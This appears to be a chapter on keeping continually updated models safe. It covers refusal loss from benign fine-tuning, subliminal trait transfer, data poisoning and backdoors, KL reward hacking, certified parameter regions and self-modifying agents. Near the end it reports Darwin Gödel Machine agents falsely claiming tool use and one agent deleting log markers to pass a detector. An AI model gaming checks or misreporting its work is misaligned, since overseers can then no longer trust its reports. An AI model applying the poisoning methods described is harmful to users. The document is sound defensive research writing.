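Privacy losses accumulate each time the system updates. By the simplest accounting, 52 weekly updates at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52 for the year, which guarantees practically no privacy. Setting ε to 0.01 each week keeps the yearly total at 0.52 but makes the noise a hundred times larger, about 0.0005, or 1% of an uninsulated home's heat loss. The loss of accuracy is greater with fewer homes.

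Differential privacy also gives some protection against a device that sends false data, because no single home can change the probabilities much. This protection weakens when devices act together. At ε = 1, the limit on the change rises from a factor of 2.7 for one home to about 22,000 for ten. None of these methods corrects a mistake that all homes share. For example, if residents everywhere say nothing when they are cold, the system will learn the wrong temperature even if every device sends accurate data.

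### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Updates to a language model can be unsafe even if a company removes every false, malicious or unrepresentative record from the data. The defences so far are based on the assumption that the danger lies in bad data. Controlling the data is also difficult when agents gather their own experience, as Shao and colleagues point out.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, meaning they trained the finished models further on smaller sets of examples. They used five harmless datasets and produced 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

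The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 models in the main experiment that trained on it, raising harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, in which mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so one safe run doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

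In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise was already 9 points after 200 examples and reached 22 by the end. Frequent small updates therefore offer little protection by themselves.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity from the end of the request, the classifier was at least 97.7% accurate in every model. Using activity from just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. This suggests that fine-tuned models still recognise harm, but that fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal, although the models may not use the information the classifier detects.

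*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar explanation mathematically and argues that this is also why refusals can be recovered. Filtering the data for harmful content doesn't prevent the loss of refusals, because the data contains nothing harmful to remove. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about harmless samples that weaken safety. A company therefore has to test refusals after each update, even if the data looked clean.

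### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model can also pass a preference to another model through data that never mentions that preference. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, say, owls, and then have it write lists of numbers. They filter the lists and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what is left. The student becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

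The effect can be large. A student trained on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. A classifier trained to tell one trait's number lists from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. But the effect was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, almost absent in the model Ministral 8B, and reversed for a few animals.

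Rewriting the data doesn't reliably help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases of ordinary text carried a preference for dolphins about as strongly when the text contradicted that preference (18.1 points) as when it was unrelated (19.1 points).

Nief, Fu and colleagues dispute how general subliminal learning is in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added set and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. They could not check what caused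 the effect in the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The effect's dependence on context makes it fragile but also easier to miss. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on filtered numbers generated by the previous model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Without the usual standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the shift towards them on every test question.

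These chains resemble an update loop in which a model learns from its own outputs, except that each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model. A deployed system usually continues from its current version, and this experiment doesn't show whether the trait would then fade faster or build up. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three starting teachers because much of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the percentages aren't typical rates.

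Some defences look promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight new tasks and presents a method that detects and prevents it without harming performance. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modified training method reduced the transfer while keeping most of the intended learning, and worked better than paraphrasing the data or freezing some of the model's layers. A simpler precaution is to record which model produced each piece of training data and test that model for unwanted traits.

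### A few hundred poisoned samples

Poisoned data are examples that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour. They often create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One might expect a large amount of honest data to outweigh their effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The attack's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their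 share of the training data.

Ordinary users may be able to supply that many poisoned examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access, using only prompts and votes, could make a model assert false facts or write insecure code for everyone. The attack took a few hundred interactions and barely changed the model's general ability. In the main experiments with fictional facts, poisoned examples made up 10% of the feedback, far more than one person would contribute to a large service. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a service's size protects it less than it appears to. Capping the number of votes counted from each account would address this directly, though an attacker could get around the cap by opening many accounts.

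Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model instructed to answer in German, in response to requests that included the name Michael. The student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without the name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not.

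Their explanation resembles the problem of separating a from b in a house at a steady temperature. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can't determine which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, and this contrast links German to the name. The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Adding clean examples to examples of cheating on tests raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the instructions that had accompanied the cheating.

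The experiments used small models. Souly and colleagues found that later clean training slowly weakened a backdoor the model had already learned. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run, so their result doesn't show what happens when clean data arrive a week after the poisoned data. It does show that a batch can pass every test on its own and still cause harm when combined with others. A company that replays old examples alongside new ones therefore needs to test the model after training it on the whole mixture, and the tests need to include inputs with names, phrases or settings found in only part of the data.

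## Limiting how far the parameters can move

Clean, representative data can still make a model's behaviour harmful, so a company may want to restrict the update itself as well as the data behind it. A soft limit penalises the new version more the further it moves from the reference version, while a hard limit sets a boundary that no update may cross. Soft limits are common and take little compute, but only a hard limit can come with a proof about how the updated model will behave.

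### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a widely used soft limit called elastic weight consolidation. When a model that has learned an old task trains on a new one, the training minimises

error on the new task + sum over all parameters of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance to that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important parameters.

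Importance measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to the parameter. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it as Fᵢ, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the parameter changes. In the heating model, Fᵢ is proportional to the average square of the quantity the parameter multiplies. When it is 20 degrees colder outside than inside and the heater is at half power, the square is 400 for the heat loss a and 0.25 for the heater effect b. The spring on a is therefore 1,600 times as stiff as the spring on b, because a affects the prediction more. Raising a by 0.01 changes the predicted temperature by 0.2 degrees, while raising b by 0.01 changes it by 0.005 degrees.

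The ratings are only as reliable as the data used to compute them. In the summer example, where the heater setting fell to 0.01, the importance of b would be 2,500 times lower than at half power, so a company that computed importance from summer records would leave b almost free to drift.

In one of the original tests of elastic weight consolidation, a network learned a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all parameters equally protected the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly. When the penalty depended on how important each parameter was to earlier tasks, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. The method also helped when a network learned ten Atari games in sequence, where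 ordinary training never mastered more than one, but it didn't perform as well as training a separate network for each game.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for the reason by adding random noise to a network trained on a single game. Noise confined to changes that the importance ratings treated as having no effect still hurt the score as much as noise spread over all the parameters in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters don't matter. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the original derivation covers only two tasks and that the method's use over more tasks is open to question. This matters for a controller that updates weekly, since it could go through fifty tasks in a year.

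### Penalties on changed outputs

A company cares about what its model does rather than where its parameters are, so it can penalise changes in the outputs instead. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, first run the old model on the new training examples and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories. Training then minimises

error on the new task + λ × mismatch with the recorded probabilities

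The method takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1 before measuring the mismatch. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so unlikely categories count for more. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) still uses the method, with the same rescaling.

The method is convenient because it needs no old data, but this is also its main weakness. Li and Hoiem warn that the new examples may represent the old task poorly, although the method worked well in their experiments. A heating controller that matches its predecessor on every mild April day may still behave differently on a freezing January morning. Running the old model on winter records as well would cover those conditions.

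Language models have a similar penalty. When companies train them on human feedback, the usual aim, as *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives it, is to maximise

average reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's responses. Suppose the old model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the new one refuses 90%. On those requests D is 0.14. If they make up 1% of all requests, they add only 0.0014 to the overall average, so a company that monitors the average could easily miss a tenfold rise in harmful answers.

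### When the reward outweighs the penalty

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on moving the parameters. Suppose the penalty acts on a parameter like a spring of stiffness k, and training gains g points of reward for every unit the parameter rises. The two forces balance at a distance of g/k. With k = 10, the parameter moves by 0.1 when g = 1 and by 2 when g = 20. Raising the penalty strength λ shortens every move, including the useful ones, but no fixed λ keeps the parameter within a given distance for all possible rewards. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) make this objection to elastic weight consolidation in *SAFEADAPT*, and agents they trained with it lost some of their safe behaviour.

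KL penalties have a further weakness when the reward contains errors. Suppose a useless response receives an inflated score of t. If the new model gives this response with probability 10/t, its average score rises by about 10 points. The KL cost depends on how likely the response was under the old model:

| Inflated score t | Cost if the old probability was 1/t² | Cost if the old probability was e^(−t) |
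|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000017 | 10.0 |

In the middle column, the same gain becomes easier to achieve as the inflated score rises. Statisticians call such scores heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed, as in the right-hand column, and independent of true usefulness, relaxing the KL penalty makes the best model more useful.

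Their tests were fairly reassuring. They examined two reward models, which score responses, and the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score. But they expect that real errors are not independent of usefulness, and future reward models could have heavier tails. A reward with a maximum value avoids the problem in the table, though training can still exploit errors below the maximum.

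### Training only a small added part

A company can also freeze the existing parameters and train only a small addition, as LoRA does. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly, which makes a bad update easy to reverse. But the size of the addition is a poor predictor of its effect, because the frozen and added parameters produce the output together.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B on examples of insecure code. Training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) made the model give harmful answers on a broad range of subjects, while retraining all its parameters on the same examples did not. This result covers only one model and one kind of data, but it shows that training fewer parameters isn't safer in itself.

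### Small changes with large effects

All these methods are harder to trust because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. In a network with ten layers that each multiply their input by a weight of 1, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Choices between options can be even more sensitive. If a model scores refusing at 0.51 and complying at 0.49, and picks the higher, a change of just over 0.02 in either score can reverse its decision.

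Large parameter changes can also leave behaviour almost unchanged. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 networks trained on a problem in number theory. Their parameters differed widely, but pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of predictions on average. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), adding one training example moved a model's parameters by 44.1% of the distance between two models trained from different random starting points. On a measure based on prediction error, the change was only 3.0% of the difference between two such models.

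A cap on distance can therefore exclude harmless updates and admit harmful ones.

### Certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues exclude harmful updates with certified regions. A set of parameter values T is a certified region if it is connected, contains the current parameters and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) over P ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

As before, φ is the violation score, P describes how often each situation occurs, and δ is the threshold. If the current parameters pass, they form a certified region on their own, but that region allows no learning, so the aim is to find a large region.

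Once the company has a region, it can train on any data with any method. If a training step takes the parameters outside the region, projection moves them to the nearest point inside it, as the cap on the heater estimate did with one parameter. The guarantee holds even if the data is poisoned, because every version that projection produces lies inside the region.

A model with two weights shows how the calculation works. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose the output for this input must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. If each weight can move by r in either direction, the output can move by up to 2r, so r can be at most 0.25. The certified region is then a box:

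- the first weight can be anywhere from 1.75 to 2.25
- the second weight can be anywhere from −1.25 to −0.75.

The lowest output in the box is 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5, and the highest is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5.

Now suppose a training update would move the weights to (2.6, −1.6). The output is still 1, so the change is safe, but both weights lie outside the box. Projection clips them to (2.25, −1.25) and discards most of the update. The safe weights are those that add up to between 0.5 and 1.5. They form an infinite diagonal strip, and a box can cover only part of it. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar limitation, because it penalises the move to (2.6, −1.6) exactly as much as a move to (2.6, −0.4), which raises the output to 2.2.

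If the company still has the reference input, it can make the safe change in stages. It computes a new box of the same size around (2.25, −1.25). The next update can then reach (2.5, −1.5), and the box after that contains (2.6, −1.6). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do something similar with stored examples from earlier tasks. The requirement has to stay at 0.5 to 1.5 throughout so that small losses can't add up from one version to the next.

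### Bounding the outputs and enlarging the box

In a network with several layers, a method called interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer in turn. Suppose the two-weight model feeds a second layer whose weight lies between 2.9 and 3.1. The first layer's output is 1 ± 0.5 and the new weight is 3 ± 0.1, so the centre of the result is 3. The fast formula that the researchers use adds up the possible deviations:

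3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.65

This gives an output between 1.35 and 4.65. The true range is 1.45 to 4.65, so the bound is slightly too wide, but it never leaves out a possible output.

For a classifier, the method compares the lowest possible score of the right answer with the highest possible score of each wrong one. If the right answer's score is still higher, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The certified accuracy is the share of reference examples that pass this test, and no permitted update can lower accuracy on the reference examples below it. Bounding an example's scores takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary prediction.

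To find a large box, the search tries to maximise

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case violation rate)

The search alternates between adjusting the sides of the box to increase this total and checking the worst case. While the worst case exceeds the threshold, the search raises λ, which increases the penalty for violations. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search instead uses the probability the model gives to the right answer. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

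A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, a box that allowed the first weight to move by 0.4 and the second by 0.1 would also be safe. Its area is 0.16 instead of 0.25, but it would be better for a task that depends mainly on the first weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search tended to give more room to weights that hardly mattered and to restrict those needed for the next task. They therefore save several boxes along the way, stop the search early and, during training, use whichever box suits the new data.

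Knowing something about the next task helps much more. In one test with handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on its second task. The researchers then used a small sample of that task to identify the weights it needed, froze 82.5% of the weights and enlarged the box for the rest. Accuracy rose to 73%. Freezing 95% of the weights cut accuracy to 7% or less. A heating company can get such a sample before it expands into a known type of home, but not before a change it doesn't foresee.

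### How many samples a certificate needs

The certificate is meant to cover all the situations in P, but the company can check only a finite sample. A low violation rate in the sample may be luck, so the measured worst case has to beat the threshold by a margin. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality:

measured worst-case rate ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

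N is the number of samples and β is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Suppose the heating company wants rooms out of range for at most 1% of hours and sets β at 5%. With 10,000 sampled hours, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so even a sample with no violations would not be enough. The company needs about 15,000 hours without a violation, or 100,000 hours with a violation rate of at most 0.61%.

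The formula assumes independent samples from P. Twenty homes, each with 5,088 hours from October to April, supply over 100,000 hours. But a system that fails in a draughty house during one hour tends to fail there in others, so this sample carries much less information than the same number of hours from thousands of homes. As with validation data, the final certificate also needs samples that were not used in the search.

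### Results on digits, pictures and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared certified regions with ordinary training, elastic weight consolidation, Li and Hoiem's method and InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it. In the first benchmark, Split-MNIST, a small network learned the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. They ran each experiment 100 times.

The methods' performance depended on the classification task. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, all the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well. When it had to identify a digit from among all those seen so far, accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated, but certified regions were competitive with the other methods. When it had to classify digits as odd or even, certified regions had similar average accuracy to the other methods and retained the first pair better. InterContiNet's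 boxes often shrank until they allowed almost no learning.

Storing old examples helped considerably. With 15,000 stored, certified regions outperformed A-GEM, a method that also reuses old data, at choosing among all the digits. The computation was modest for a network of this size. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, 13 of which were spent finding the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

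Split-CIFAR uses small colour photographs, and each task pairs an animal with a vehicle, such as a cat with a truck. The researchers trained all of ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and only its last layer after that, so the certificates cover only changes to that layer.

The experiments with language models have the same restriction. For hate-speech detection, the researchers took five models that convert text into lists of numbers, froze them and trained a single layer on top. They certified a region for this layer on one dataset, Jigsaw, and then updated the layer on five others. The updates kept a guaranteed level of accuracy on Jigsaw, though sometimes with slightly worse results on the new data. Some matched or beat the baseline, but the baseline used only one of the five models, so a higher score could come from a better text model.

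The last experiment started with a classifier trained to judge sentiment in English and updated it for other languages. Three of the text models gave results comparable to those of elastic weight consolidation, and occasionally better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the certified accuracies as conservative but useful. Their results are good evidence that certified regions work for a classifier's final layer, but they don't show that anyone can certify updates to a whole language model.

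### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues extended certified regions to agents that learn from rewards. Their method, SafeAdapt, needs a rule that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state at the next step. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then finds a box of parameters that keeps the agent's preferred action safe in all those states. During training on the new task, it clips the parameters to the box after every training step.

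To make the search work, the method uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions, a total above m/(m + 1) is enough to ensure that the agent prefers a safe action. For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe, a total above 0.75 leaves less than 0.25 for the unsafe action, while at least one safe action must have more than 0.25. The condition is stricter than necessary, because an agent that spreads its probability widely can prefer a safe action without meeting it.

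The SafeAdapt experiments used small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. Each agent learned one layout safely and then adapted to another. The averages below are from tests after that adaptation. "EWC" stands for elastic weight consolidation.

| Game | Method | Risky states handled safely, old layout | Episodes without harm, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
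|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | No limit | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | No limit | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | No limit | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
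| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a small loss of safety in individual states caused many failures, because one wrong step ends an episode. SafeAdapt prevented this but earned somewhat less reward on the larger grid. The comparison may slightly understate how well elastic weight consolidation can work, because it used the same penalty strength in both games, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more safe behaviour.

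The guarantee covers the agent's safety on the old layout, but not its skill. In Poisoned Apple, the agent still avoided every bad apple on that layout after adapting with SafeAdapt, but its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The guarantee also doesn't cover new hazards, so an agent in Frozen Lake could fall into any hole that wasn't on the old map.

SafeAdapt also assumes that the agent always takes the action it scores highest. Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so an unsafe word with a probability of 0.2 would appear a fifth of the time even if a safe word scored higher.

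For the heating controller, the risky states might be all those where the room is at 25 degrees or more. With room temperatures from 25 to 30 in half-degree steps and outdoor temperatures from −20 to 40 in whole degrees, there are 671 such states, and checking them all is easy. Adding three more sensors with ten possible readings each raises the number to 671,000. For an agent that reads text or camera images, nobody could list every state.

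### What a specification can capture

A certificate covers only the behaviour that its violation score measures. If a heating controller is certified only on room temperature, the certified region still includes versions that heat empty homes. Violations are harder to score for language models, because whether an answer is honest depends on the whole text. If a second model judges the answer, the bounds have to be propagated through that model too.

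Simple measures may also miss real changes. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed several language models during LoRA training. In three of them, refusals of harmful requests stayed around 2–3%, too low for any change to stand out. A certificate based on refusal rates would have missed that the models' internal activity reorganised substantially and that, by a finer measure, their predictions of the next word changed too.

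### When the reference data go out of date

The certificate for the two-weight model covers only the input (1, 1). If the sensors start sending (3, 3), the weights (2.25, −0.75), which are still inside the box, produce an output of 4.5, three times the limit.

The same thing happens when the company's customers change. Suppose it has certified a violation rate of at most 1%, and then a fifth of all hours start coming from a type of home missing from the reference data. In the worst case, all of those hours are violations, and the guaranteed limit for the whole fleet rises to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. The real rate may be much lower, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. The company would have to collect data from the new homes and compute a new region.

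*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses a related problem for certificates that cover a system's movements. When a new unsafe area appears after release, the method repairs the certificate near that area, keeps the old one elsewhere, and places conditions on every step that crosses between the two. This can save a lot of work, but someone must first notice the new unsafe area.

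### Loose bounds in deep networks

Interval bounds widen as they pass through a network, partly because they don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose one layer produces a value between 0.5 and 1.5, and a later layer subtracts that value from itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

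Depth also makes the outputs more sensitive to each weight. If a network has one layer with a weight of 1, and its output for an input of 1 must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the weight can move by 0.5. With ten such layers, each weight can move by only about 0.04, even if the bounds are exact.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that early layers are restricted most, because their intervals pass through every later layer. In a deep enough network, the early layers are practically frozen and only the last ones can learn. Some methods calculate tighter bounds but take more computation. Without tighter bounds, a large model can be certified only for a tiny range of parameter values or only for its last few layers.

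An alternative to clipping the parameters to a box is to calculate where training can take them. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a set that contains every model training could produce if up to k of its examples were different. If that set fell inside a certified region, a company could accept any update trained on such data without clipping it. But unlike clipping, which works with any data and training method, this calculation requires knowing both.

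Another approach is to build the property into the model, so that it holds for every possible parameter value. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves that, for one type of layer, raising an input always moves the output in a known direction, however the layer is trained. The heating company could do the same on a small scale by replacing b with e^c and learning c. Since e^c is always positive, no update could make the controller predict that turning up the heater cools the room. But the company can't guarantee a comfortable room this way, because comfort also depends on the house.

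## Systems that rewrite their own code and learning rules

Writing b as e^c prevents training from making the controller predict that the heater cools a room, but only while the program calculates e^c. A system that can edit its own code could replace e^c with c. If c were −1, the controller would then make the prediction that the company meant to exclude.

Certified regions depend on the surrounding program in the same way. The model with weights 2 and −1 was certified to give an output between 0.5 and 1.5 for the input (1, 1). If an edit multiplies every output by 10 before it reaches the heater, the heater receives 10 for that input, even though both weights are still inside their certified box. The projection step that moves parameters back into the box is also code, so an edit can delete it.

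Changes to the learning rule are harder to catch because they have no immediate effect. Suppose the rule lets the parameter *a* move by at most 0.005 a week, and an edit raises this limit to 0.05. On the day of the edit, both versions heat every home identically, so comparing their outputs shows no difference. Ten weeks later, *a* could have moved by 0.5 instead of 0.05. An update check for such changes therefore has to assess how the system will develop. It can require a proof that the change is good, or a trial of the change before it is adopted.

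### Proof before change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code and environment, and a goal expressed as a utility, a number that measures how well things are going. It then searches for proofs that a rewrite would increase its expected future utility, and may make the rewrite only after finding one, according to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016).

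Some changes to the heating controller would pass easily. Suppose the program predicts the temperature for 100 possible heater settings and recalculates the heat loss, a × (O − T), each time. A rewrite that calculates it once and reuses the result gives the same predictions with 99 fewer multiplications. A few lines of algebra prove that nothing else changes.

Proving that a new weather-forecasting routine makes homes more comfortable, however, would require formal assumptions about the climate, the insulation and the residents. If the assumptions set heat loss at 0.05 and the owner has since insulated the house, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the house as it is now.

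Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems. They give the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and no one can work out which from the code.

### Testing before change

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still run and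 edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the best of 80 agents exaggerates the improvement a little, but chance can't explain a 30-point gain on a test of up to 200 problems. The improvement also carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

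Worse agents can enter the archive too. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the new agent scored below its parent, yet further changes along the same path led to an agent that beat all its predecessors. Keeping worse agents makes sense for a search in an isolated environment, where Zhang and colleagues ran every agent. A heating company could search in the same way on simulated houses, but it would need a stricter rule for choosing which version to install in real ones.

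A programming score also doesn't measure many other aspects of a system's behaviour. One of the improvements was to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Shao and colleagues found that a similar redesign made a coding system far less likely to refuse requests for malicious software. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but neither benchmark would have detected a similar drop in refusals.

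The system also gamed a test. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, and Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system correct this. Their detector relied on markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing. Requiring a proof would not have prevented this if the goal had been the same score, because a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers would raise that score.

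Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on conditions they don't include. Suppose an edit makes the controller skip its overheating rule after 1 March. No number of simulations dated January and February would reveal the fault, but an engineer reading the code would see the date.

Among later systems, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying the system editable as well.

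### Why no checker can judge every program

A company cannot avoid both kinds of difficulty by building a checker that reads any program and always determines correctly whether it will ever overheat a room. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

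The reason goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist.

A heating controller can be built around any program M. The controller first runs M with its outputs disconnected. If M stops, the controller turns the heater to full power and leaves it there. The room overheats exactly when M stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a controller will overheat the room would also solve the halting problem.

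*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In heating terms, the controller searches these numbers for an exception and disables its overheating rule if it finds one. It is safe only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with such a program.

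Pérez-Acle also proves that duties are harder to check than prohibitions. A checker can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation occurs, but it can't confirm that every safe program is safe. With a duty, such as eventually answering every request, it can't confirm every violation or every case of compliance. A request that has gone unanswered for a week may still be answered tomorrow, and answering one request doesn't guarantee that the program will answer the next.

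According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), the same difficulty applies to verifying whether a system's way of changing itself preserves safety. Having a more capable AI supervisor do the checking doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to verify the supervisor.

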